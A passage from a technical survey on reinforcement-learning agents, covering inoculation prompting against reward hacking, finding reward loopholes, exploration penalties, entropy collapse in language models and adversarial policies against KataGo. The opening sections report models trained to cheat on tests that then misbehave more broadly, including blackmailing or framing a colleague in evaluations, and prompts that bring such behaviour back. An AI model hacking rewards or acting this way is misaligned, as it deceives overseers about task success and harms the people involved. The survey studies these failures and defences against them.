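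Inoculation may also limit the wider effects of learning to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built an open version of a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack programming tasks began to misbehave in unrelated situations. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. They then measured misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, partly by giving the model opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

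Across five training runs, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but scored about as low as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to produce the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than the models that hadn't been trained on these documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the effects of training it to behave that way.

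The evidence for inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit. The models in that replication rarely misbehaved in the first place and the error bars were wide, so the result is weak evidence either way.

A model that behaves well under ordinary prompts may still show the unwanted behaviour under others. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, reports that telling an inoculated model that it is evil easily brings the behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that some harmless prompts also bring it back, such as one telling the model to be as truth-seeking as possible.

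They also tested whether it helps if the model learns from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so, and then asked it unrelated questions. When they repeated the training instruction word for word, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. The model that had learned from its own answers gave no such answers in these tests after a similar-sounding harmless instruction or an opposite one.

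This is a serious limitation for a model that strangers can prompt. It would matter less for a game agent whose designer controlled every request, but these experiments all used language models, which already associate cheating with other bad behaviour.

### Finding a hack before release

The most direct remedy is a better measure, and Knox and colleagues describe a way to test one. The designer takes a recorded game that contains the unwanted behaviour, removes that behaviour with as few changes as possible, and calculates the reward for both versions. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. For Sony's agent, this would mean comparing an explosive shot with an aimed one. A constraint on the number of parts removed would have the same loophole.

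The designer can also track an audit metric, a measure that plays no part in the reward. For the same agent, this could be the number of whole parts it removes or the share that come off in explosions. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the rewarded measure kept improving while the share of puzzles solved correctly fell, so a designer tracking only the reward would have concluded that the agent was improving. But an audit metric can become less reliable when it is used to select agents. If a designer trains fifty agents and keeps the one with the best audit score, that choice also favours agents that happen to exploit flaws in the metric.

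Early stopping means ending training before the true reward collapses, or going back to a version from before the collapse. The collapses that Skalse and colleagues describe suggest that this could work, but do not test it. The designer needs an audit metric to know when to stop, and may have little time to act. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, models that had seen examples of cheating learned to exploit the reward within 100 training steps. Stopping early also gives up whatever the agent would have learned later, which could be a lot in self-play.

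Human review can catch faults that nobody thought to measure, provided that the reviewer sees the games where they occur and recognises them. If 1.2% of examples contain cheating, as in o4-mini's solutions, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 30% chance of seeing none of it. With 300 examples, the chance falls to about 3%. Recognising a hack is harder in ordinary programming problems than in the arithmetic puzzles, because an honest mistake can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Khalifa and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human reviewers and found agreement between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

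## How penalties suppress useful exploration

A penalty can leave the best strategy unchanged and still stop an agent from learning it. Agents usually carry out an unfamiliar strategy badly at first, so early attempts bring the full penalty and almost none of the benefit. The agent then drops the strategy before practising it enough to do it well.

### A detour worth taking

A small example, derived here rather than tested by experiment, shows how this happens. An agent can stay where it is, which earns nothing, or take a five-step detour that pays 10 at the end. Each step costs 1, so completing the detour is worth 10 − 5 = 5, and no other choice is better. But the agent is a beginner. After each step it continues with a probability of only 0.1, and otherwise it gives up at no further cost. The expected value of starting is

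$$10(0.1)^4 - (1 + 0.1 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^3 + 0.1^4) \approx 0.001 - 1.111 = -1.11$$

Without the penalty, the detour does better than the alternative by only 0.001. Policy-gradient training makes an action more likely if it does better than the alternative, so the unpenalised agent gets a very weak push towards the detour and the penalised agent gets a strong push away from it. Even a penalty of 0.001 per step would make the detour worse than the alternative.

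This table shows the value of taking the next step at each point in the detour.

| Steps already taken | Share of detours that get this far | Value with the penalty | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −1.11 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 100% | −1.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10% | −1.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1% | −0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 |

With the penalty, the last decision is the only one where the agent learns to continue. In principle, it could learn the detour backwards from there. Once it always takes the fifth step, the fourth is worth −1 + 9 = 8, then the third becomes worthwhile, and so on. But it reaches the last decision in only one detour out of 1,000, and it learns from almost every detour not to start one. Starting has a positive average return only once the agent continues about 74% of the time at each step.

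### An invisible path

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes an experiment similar to this example. Agents had to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to find the path by trial and error and remember it. Reaching the goal within 128 steps earned a reward of 1. In one version, each step off the path also subtracted 1/128. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, and even 30 mistakes would subtract only 0.23.

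The experiment covered six kinds of network, each trained ten times. Without the penalty, the five kinds that had a memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of tests. With the penalty, none of the six ever reached it. For most of training, the typical episode contained no wrong steps and ran to the time limit, because the agents only moved around on squares where they risked no penalty.

The agents were weak even without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect a good learner. The same kind of penalty did much less harm in a second task, where every move lowered the reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the agents having nowhere to settle without losing reward.

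An agent may also do nothing because that is the best policy under its reward, in which case more exploration wouldn't help. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. Similarly, *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot that was rewarded only at the end of each episode and penalised throughout, more heavily when it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run. A designer can distinguish this problem from failed exploration by calculating how much reward the intended behaviour would receive. If it would receive more than the agent currently does, as in the detour, the agent hasn't found the behaviour or hasn't learned to do it well.

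### What OpenAI Five learned to avoid

An agent can stop using a useful action even if the designer never penalises it, because using it badly reduces the agent's reward. Berner and colleagues saw this when they moved control of actions from scripts to the policy. Even when they did so gradually, the agent might quickly learn never to use the new action, and so miss the few situations where it helped. It could then fail to learn, or unlearn, other parts of the game that depended on using the action well.

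Suppose an action earns a reward of 0.5 in 2% of situations and a penalty of 0.05 in the rest. An agent that can't yet tell these situations apart loses 0.039 on average each time it uses the action, so it learns to stop using it. The agent would gain from the action if it could recognise the situations that reward it, but it can only learn to do so by continuing to try the action.

OpenAI's agents similarly kept avoiding the monster Roshan even once they were strong enough to fight it. To fix this, OpenAI set Roshan's health in each training game to a random level between zero and normal. The agents received Roshan's maximum health as an input, so they could learn to attack only when the monster was weak enough.

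The published rewards suggest why this might work. Killing Roshan yields an item called the Aegis, which gave every hero on the team a reward of 5, while a hero that died lost 1. If a failed attack kills all five heroes and nothing else affects the reward, attacking has a positive expected reward when the probability of success is above 1/6. A team that can never beat Roshan at full health is far below that threshold. If it can beat Roshan at up to 20% of full health, randomizing Roshan's health raises its success rate to 20%, which makes attacking worthwhile on average. Berner and colleagues don't report a comparison with fixed health, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

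### Penalties that widen exploration

A penalty on the familiar behaviour encourages exploration instead. In the detour example, suppose in some episodes the agent loses 2 for staying where it is. Starting the detour still has an expected value of −1.11, but that is now 0.89 better than staying, so the agent gets the practice it needs.

OpenAI randomly assigned lanes to its Dota 2 agents to make their games more varied. Berner and colleagues argue that an agent is more likely to get stuck in a local minimum if its games are all alike. The randomness also kept agents from replacing one habit with another, though a later run without lane assignments did about as well.

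*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) provides better evidence. It compares two language-model agents that search for objects by going to places and opening and examining things. One agent lost 1/40 of the success reward for each inadmissible action, and the other had no penalty. The penalised agent soon repeated itself less and saw much more of its surroundings than the other agent, and its success rate was higher after about 50 training steps. Repeating a failed action reveals nothing new, so this penalty removed wasted attempts rather than useful ones. The comparison covers one pair of agents over 100 training steps.

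A penalty on every step, including waiting, can also help. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) studied whether it helps to return the learner to its starting point at random times. It used MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When every step before the goal carried a penalty of 1, resets made little difference because exploration was no longer what limited learning. The car could not avoid the penalty by waiting, unlike the agents on the invisible path.

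### Rewarding varied actions and new places

The most common remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds $c\,H(\pi)$ to the training objective, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. In OpenAI's early-training comparisons, $c = 0.01$ worked best. Smaller values made exploration harder, though the agents still learned something with no bonus. Larger values did much worse because they made the actions too random.

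An entropy bonus may do little against a large penalty. If the value of starting the detour stays at −1.11, the odds of starting are $e^{-1.11/c}$, where $c$ is the bonus coefficient. This follows from the formula for a KL penalty with a reference that chooses both actions equally often. At $c = 0.5$ the agent starts about 10% of the time, but at $c = 0.1$ it starts about once in 66,000 opportunities. Even with the larger bonus, the agent must then take four more steps in the right direction.

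Varied actions also don't guarantee varied experience. On the invisible path, the penalised agents kept acting quite randomly, but only on the safe squares. Malegaonkar and colleagues got them exploring again with a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for observations that are new or unlike those it has already had in the episode. With such a bonus, the two best networks reached the goal in 55% to 59% of tests despite the penalty, about as often as with the bonus and no penalty. One of the two bonuses they tried was only 0.3 times as large per step as the penalty, so it didn't have to outweigh the penalty to work.

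The benefit depended on memory, since two older kinds of network reached only 13% to 17%. A novelty bonus can also lower performance when the reward is already helpful. In a version that rewarded agents for progress along the path, one of the bonuses cut the RetNet network's success rate from 75% to 61%.

A robot that loses reward for hard impacts may learn not to touch anything. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this by training a second model to predict the penalty and giving the robot a curiosity reward for contacts whose penalty the model predicts badly. The curiosity reward should fade as the predictions improve, while the penalty for hard impacts remains.

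### Changing when the penalty applies

If an agent needs practice before a penalised action earns more reward than it loses, the designer can leave the penalty out at first. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for a four-legged robot, which could otherwise learn to stand still because that reduces several penalties at once. It multiplies the penalties by a factor that rises slowly from 0 to 1, so the robot first learns to follow the commanded speed in any way it can and then refines its movement. In the detour example, an agent that has learned to finish every time earns 10 without the penalty and 5 with it, so it would gain nothing by stopping.

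Removing a penalty late in training works less well for this purpose, because by then the agent may choose the detour so rarely that it recovers very slowly, as with other habits learned early. An expiring penalty makes more sense when it is meant to push the agent into varied situations, like OpenAI's lane penalty, which ended at a random time in each game.

Applying the penalty in only some episodes helps if the agent can tell which ones they are. Suppose the detour penalty is active in 25% of episodes, the same share as each of AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards. An agent that can't tell when it is active expects 0.001 − 0.25 × 1.11 = −0.28 from starting and still learns to stay put. If the network receives an input showing whether the penalty is active, starting is worth +0.001 in the other 75% of episodes. The agent can practise in those episodes, and some of the skill may carry over to the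 penalised ones because the same network handles both.

Episodes with no request serve the same purpose in a conditioned policy. Sony trained its agent with some of these episodes but didn't train a version without them, so their contribution to exploration is unclear.

### Starting closer to the reward

A designer can also keep the penalty and make the first successes easier. If some episodes begin four steps into the detour, the next step is worth 9, and the agent soon learns to take it. Starting one step earlier is then worth 8, and still earlier starts are worth 7, 6 and 5. The agent now values the detour more highly at every step, even though the penalty is the same. The Generals.io agents that started a few squares from the enemy general learned in a similar way, although their obstacle was a rare reward rather than a penalty.

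OpenAI also randomised heroes' starting level, gold, armour, speed and other attributes. An unusually strong hero can succeed at something that an ordinary hero would learn to avoid. As with Roshan, the agent must eventually manage the task from a normal start, so some of the easier starts must be only slightly easier than normal.

### Leaving exploration to other agents

Another option is to train separate agents without the penalty. AlphaStar's exploiters looked for new strategies separately, but the main agent encountered those strategies by playing against them. This teaches it to counter a strategy, but not necessarily to use it.

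To learn the strategy itself, the main agent needs to train on the explorer's games. An unpenalised explorer that completes the detour produces a record worth 5 even after the program subtracts the penalty. Sony's training method could learn from such a record by relabelling it, but PPO can't easily learn from it.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Since 2025, researchers have closely studied how language models come to explore less when trained on maths and programming problems. Most of these models have no opponent, so the results apply only indirectly to self-play. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its entropy measures how varied its choices are. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop that can occur without a penalty. Training raises the probability of answers that succeeded, which lowers the entropy. The model then tries fewer alternatives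 and finds fewer new successes, so its choices narrow further. Researchers call the result entropy collapse.

*UloRL* (2025) attributes the loss of entropy to continued training on tokens the model has already mastered. If the probability of a token in a correct answer rises from 99% to 99.9%, the answers barely change, but the combined probability of all the alternatives falls tenfold. When training skipped such tokens, entropy rose in all three models tested.

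A KL penalty can slow the collapse in entropy because it contains an entropy bonus, but it can also discourage new solutions. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA dealt with both effects in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without countermeasures, the model's entropy fell sharply early on and stayed low. A small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, helped prevent this, as did allowing each update to raise the probability of unlikely tokens by a larger amount. Choosing tokens more randomly during training only delayed the collapse.

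But as training went on, the KL penalty increasingly dominated and the updates shrank, so the NVIDIA team occasionally replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. This is also the central idea of Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to include ProRL), the method addresses stalls that occur after a few hundred training steps because the distance from a fixed reference keeps growing.

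Resetting the reference to the current policy works like weakening the penalty. If training converges before each reset, the first round gives a policy proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$. Using that policy as the reference for the second round gives $\tau(a)\,e^{2u(a)/\lambda}$, the same as halving $\lambda$ from the start. In the earlier example with a conventional action, three resets at $\lambda = 0.2$ lower that action's share from 84.5% to 54.9%, the same as a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.05. Resets therefore restore exploration by weakening the original reference's influence.

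How a model reaches the same endpoint may still matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested resets of the reference model, using rewards from another model trained on human preferences. Weakening the KL penalty in steps that matched the resets worked better than keeping it fixed, and the resets worked better still. The paper attributes their advantage to the new reference, which keeps the model close to the good answers it has just found.

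The evidence from *Scaling Up RL* is less clear. Scores on programming problems dropped sharply when the team continued the first training run without a reset, and improved again after one. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's running averages, which determine the size of updates, and later runs changed the data, the rewards and the number of answers per problem. The final model scored about 15 percentage points higher on maths tests than the starting model, but it is not known how much of that gain came from new references.

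#### Whether to use a KL penalty at all

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty is needed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it changed GRPO's average score on five tests from 53.4 to 54.0, and another method's from 54.1 to 53.3. *iGRPO* (2026) tried several weights and settled on zero, partly to save computing time. By contrast, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL penalty got worse during training when the reward came only at the end. But that penalty measured distance from the policy that had just produced the training data, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of staying close to a fixed reference.

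A looser penalty can also make things worse. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that had to find a requested viewpoint succeeded 24.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 15.0% after training with a KL weight of 0.05, and 9.4% with a weight of 0.01. Since both results are below the starting point, the stronger penalty probably helped by limiting the damage from a poor training signal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects more generally that a KL penalty gives up exploration for safety, because it discourages useful and harmful departures equally.

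Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the starting models. The NVIDIA team argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models without earlier training in reasoning, whereas theirs already reasoned well and so had more ability to lose. Training length probably matters too, because a fixed reference does little harm while the model is still close to it.

Higher entropy isn't always better, either. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models could keep improving without losing entropy, but that entropy was an unreliable guide to performance on most tests. In *Scaling Up RL*, one change to the update limits raised entropy without improving learning. Entropy bonuses are also hard to tune for language models because results are highly sensitive to the coefficient, as *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*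 (2025) notes. Counting the different solutions a model finds is a better way to check whether it is still exploring, because a model can vary its wording while solving each problem the same way every time.

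## Brittle behaviour outside the training conditions

An agent learns its behaviour from its training games, and the behaviour may not carry over to games that differ from them. When the opponents, the map or the rules change, a steered agent can fail in three ways:

- It keeps to its role although the role no longer works, like a medic that follows its teammates into a fight they can't survive.
- It drops the role, even though the role would still be useful.
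- It turns out to play competently only against opponents that share its training.

Measuring adherence and task performance separately helps to tell these failures apart.

| Failure | Adherence in new conditions | Task performance in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a role that no longer works | Stays high | Falls |
| Drops the role | Falls | May hold up |
| Depends on familiar opponents | May be high or low | Falls against new opponents, even under the old rules |

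### How enforcing a behaviour can cause brittleness

A penalty keeps the agent away from certain situations, so it gets little practice in them. Suppose a hero with a lane penalty spends 0.5% of its time outside its lane, and a hero without one spends 40%. Over a million steps, that is 5,000 steps of experience elsewhere on the map compared with 400,000. If the enemy makes the assigned lane worthless, the penalised hero may stay there because it never learned what to do anywhere else.

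The same lack of experience can make a hero drop its role. Suppose that the assigned lane always contained friendly towers during training. A network that learned to stay near friendly towers would earn as much reward as one that learned to stay in its lane, and the hero would leave the lane too rarely for training to correct the mistake. If the developers then moved the towers, the hero would follow them. The penalty couldn't bring the hero back, because it only affects the agent during training.

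In self-play, an agent's opponents usually receive the same penalty it does, so they avoid the same actions. If a penalty reduces attacks through the forest to one game in a thousand, an agent that trains for 100,000 games faces about 100 of them. A new opponent may attack that way in every game. In the rock-paper-scissors example, agents that had stopped playing rock under a large penalty lost every game to a new opponent that always played it.

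These are arguments about what could happen, with made-up numbers. The experiments mostly concern agents without such penalties.

### Sony's agent against new enemies

Sony's agent for Horizon Forbidden West is an exception because its designers rewarded it for following styles. Capobianco and colleagues trained it against one machine at a time, then tested it against three kinds of machine that were not in its training and against pairs of its toughest enemies.

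| Enemy | Part of training | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Thunderjaw | Yes | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Two Thunderjaws | No | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| One Specter Prime | Yes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Two Specter Primes | No | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Stormbird | No | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Tremortusk | No | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Dreadwing | No | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The agent coped well with unfamiliar single machines. It won 95% of its fights against the flying Dreadwing, although it had not trained against any flying machines.

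Against two Thunderjaws, the style score kept about 90% of its value while the win rate fell by more than two thirds. This would fit an agent that keeps to a role that no longer works, but a pair is also harder to beat in any style. If the agent fought the two machines one after the other and recovered fully in between, it would beat both about 0.75² = 56% of the time for Thunderjaws and 86% for Specter Primes. The actual win rates are much lower, but the agent had to face both machines at once, and Capobianco and colleagues note that such a fight never occurs in the game itself.

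A designer could test whether the styles caused the low win rates by having the same agent fight the same pair with no style requested. If it still lost most of its fights, the problem would be fighting two machines rather than the styles. The win rate of an agent trained against pairs would show how many of the fights can be won.

The agent also kept following unhelpful requests against a familiar enemy. Of 1,140 recorded fights with the Burrower, the weakest machine, 57 reached the 20-minute time limit. Capobianco and colleagues think the reward for removing parts made the agent chase the machine, looking for the perfect shot. Going by the published weights, removing one part can earn about 1,400, while the damage needed to destroy a Burrower earns less than 3. The agent had trained on Burrowers, so this looks like a badly balanced reward rather than brittleness. More varied training, which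 might help a brittle agent, wouldn't remove the incentive to chase Burrowers.

### A blocker that lies on the ground

The game's own programming controls Sony's machines, so those tests can't show whether an agent depends on opponents that share its training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained through self-play. Gleave's team froze a trained agent, the victim, and trained a new agent, the adversary, to beat it. The adversaries trained for only 20 million steps, compared with at least 680 million for the victims.

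In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The runner lost 47% of games to its ordinary opponent but 86% to an adversarial blocker that fell over, never got up and never touched the runner. The blocker's contorted position led the runner's network to choose bad movements, and the runner fell.

Two further tests support this explanation. Blockers that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent wasn't enough to confuse the runner. When Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, typical value instead of the blocker's real position, it won 99% of games against the adversary, but its ordinary opponent beat it in 78% of theirs.

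In sumo wrestling, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary had less freedom. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

In the penalty shootout, a behaviour term may have contributed to the brittleness. The goalkeepers had trained with the permanent bonus for staying on their feet, so the kickers may have met few goalkeepers on the ground late in training. Gleave and colleagues' adversarial goalkeeper never stands up. Limp or random goalkeepers also won 30% to 50% of the time, far more often than such opponents did in the other games. But a kicker can also miss without any help from the goalkeeper, and Gleave and colleagues didn't compare kickers trained against goalkeepers that had the bonus with kickers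 trained against goalkeepers that didn't.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Alternating between the two opponents worked better, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the original adversary had beaten the original runner, but they had to do it by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them.

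### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The humanoids were clumsy, and stronger agents might be harder to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried the same approach on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned through self-play and searches possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

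The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing and ending the game too early. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the version with that rule. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a move can take over an hour.

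This adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

#### Three defences and their results

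KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The existing adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
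|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. All the adversaries in the table used variations of the ring attack. Another adversary used a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

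In the nine-round defence, 18% of the training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The defended program beat all the earlier adversaries, but small changes in the shape of the ring fooled it again. The defence did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, which limited how many the program could practise on.

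KataGo had no style rewards or lane penalties, so self-play can produce this kind of brittleness by itself. The experiment with a different network tested another explanation, that KataGo's type of network evaluates groups of stones too locally. The new type was also vulnerable, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. If an agent only plays an equal opponent that evaluates positions the same way, its training may never expose that its method of evaluating groups fails for rings. They don't rule out that a much larger network of the new type would solve the problem.

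These losses don't contradict the guarantee described earlier for two-player games, because that guarantee applies to equilibrium strategies and the losses show that KataGo hadn't reached one.

#### Defences in other games

More recent defences have also had limited success. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks in games with more than two parties. When the researchers retrained the victims against three fixed adversaries on one map, training didn't converge and the victims got worse at their ordinary task. An existing defence, PATROL, wasn't designed for this setting because it relies on theory for two-player zero-sum games.

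*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Two agents that were closely matched when they played each other were 28 percentage points apart against opponents trained to exploit them. The paper attributes the difference to search during play, but it reports only one such test of each defence and none of its main agent.

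Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league does with its exploiters. This might reveal weaknesses like the ring attack without anyone knowing about them in advance, but they didn't test this.

### Partners that expect their own habits

In cooperative games, an agent can fail even when its partner isn't trying to exploit it, as agents trained through self-play did in Overcooked in 2019. Carroll and colleagues saw the same problem in agents trained in a population, so training with several partners wasn't enough to prevent it. In a separate experiment, a planning program that accounted for human behaviour did better only when it had the exact model of its human partner. Carroll and colleagues found that the gains came from adapting to the partner during the game.

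Later work tried to make the training partners more varied. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes Fictitious Co-Play as training an agent with partners from separate self-play runs, including copies saved early in training to represent less skilled players. The agent described earlier, which spoiled its partner's tomato soup, had trained this way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* explains that tomato soup took many extra moves, so all the training partners had learned to make onion soup. The agent kept to a plan that no longer worked, although nobody had penalised it for making tomato soup.

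Another method, CoMeDi, looks for conventions that work badly with one another and trains an agent to cope with all of them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested it with 25 people. In situations where the right action depended on the convention, the self-play convention worked well only 50% of the time. Only the CoMeDi agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner, but the evidence for that was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

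More recent studies have tested more people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 participants play with several kinds of agent, each drawn from five training runs so that the result didn't depend on one lucky run. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested six methods with 73 people on two kitchen layouts. It reports that its own method, which varies both partners and kitchens, did better than the earlier ones.

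### Tests that separate the causes

If an agent trained with a behaviour term fails against a new opponent, the failure may come from the term or from self-play. Several tests can help separate these causes.

| Test | What a poor result suggests | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents or partners kept out of training | The agent depends on familiar players | The Overcooked studies and the Diplomacy tournament |
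| A newly trained best response | The agent has a weakness that its training opponents didn't exploit | Gleave and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues |
| Opponents trained without the penalty | The agent can't handle the penalised actions | NCSOFT, with its Blade & Soul agents |
| Changed rules or scenarios | The agent's habits fit only the training games | Capobianco and colleagues |
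| Matched runs with and without the behaviour term | The term itself makes the agent worse | OpenAI for lanes, and Cornelisse and colleagues for human-like driving |

A newly trained best response is the most demanding of these opponents. It estimates the agent's exploitability, which in a two-player zero-sum game is

$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

where $u$ is the new opponent's expected payoff and $v$ is the value it could guarantee itself against a perfect player. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and $v$ is 0, an adversary that wins 97% of games and loses the rest shows that exploitability is at least 0.94. An adversary that fails shows much less, because a better one might succeed.

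Training an adversary against the agents doesn't by itself show whether the behaviour term in the reward made them vulnerable. To find out, the designer has to train agents with and without the term, keep everything else the same, and train a new adversary against each. Suppose the adversaries win 70% of games against the agents without the term and 85% against those with it. The agents would then be vulnerable even without the term, and the term would add 15 percentage points. Each version needs several training runs, since a single pair could differ by that much by chance.

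None of the projects in the table reports this full comparison. NCSOFT tested its style agents against an agent without style rewards, but that opponent hadn't trained to exploit them. OpenAI trained an agent without lane assignments and measured its general skill early in training. Sony trained matched walking humanoids with and without style rewards. Those with style rewards met the requested arm position and step length about 95% of the time. The others never met the arm position and met the step length about 5% of the time. Both kinds walked fast enough, but Sony didn't test them in new conditions.

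Cornelisse and colleagues' driving experiment comes closest to testing whether a behaviour term makes agents less dependent on copies of themselves. It compared agents with and without a human reference in new scenes, among recorded human drivers. The agents with a reference caused fewer collisions, so the behaviour term seems to have reduced that dependence in this case.

Even in a complete comparison, the behaviour itself may make some of the added exploitability unavoidable. An agent that must fight only with a spear will lose to an opponent who keeps out of reach, however well it has trained. To check this, the designer can continue training the agent against the adversary with the behaviour term still in place. If the agent learns to win while keeping the behaviour, the original weakness came from a lack of practice. If it doesn't, the required behaviour may be the problem, and the designer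 has to decide whether it is worth the losses.
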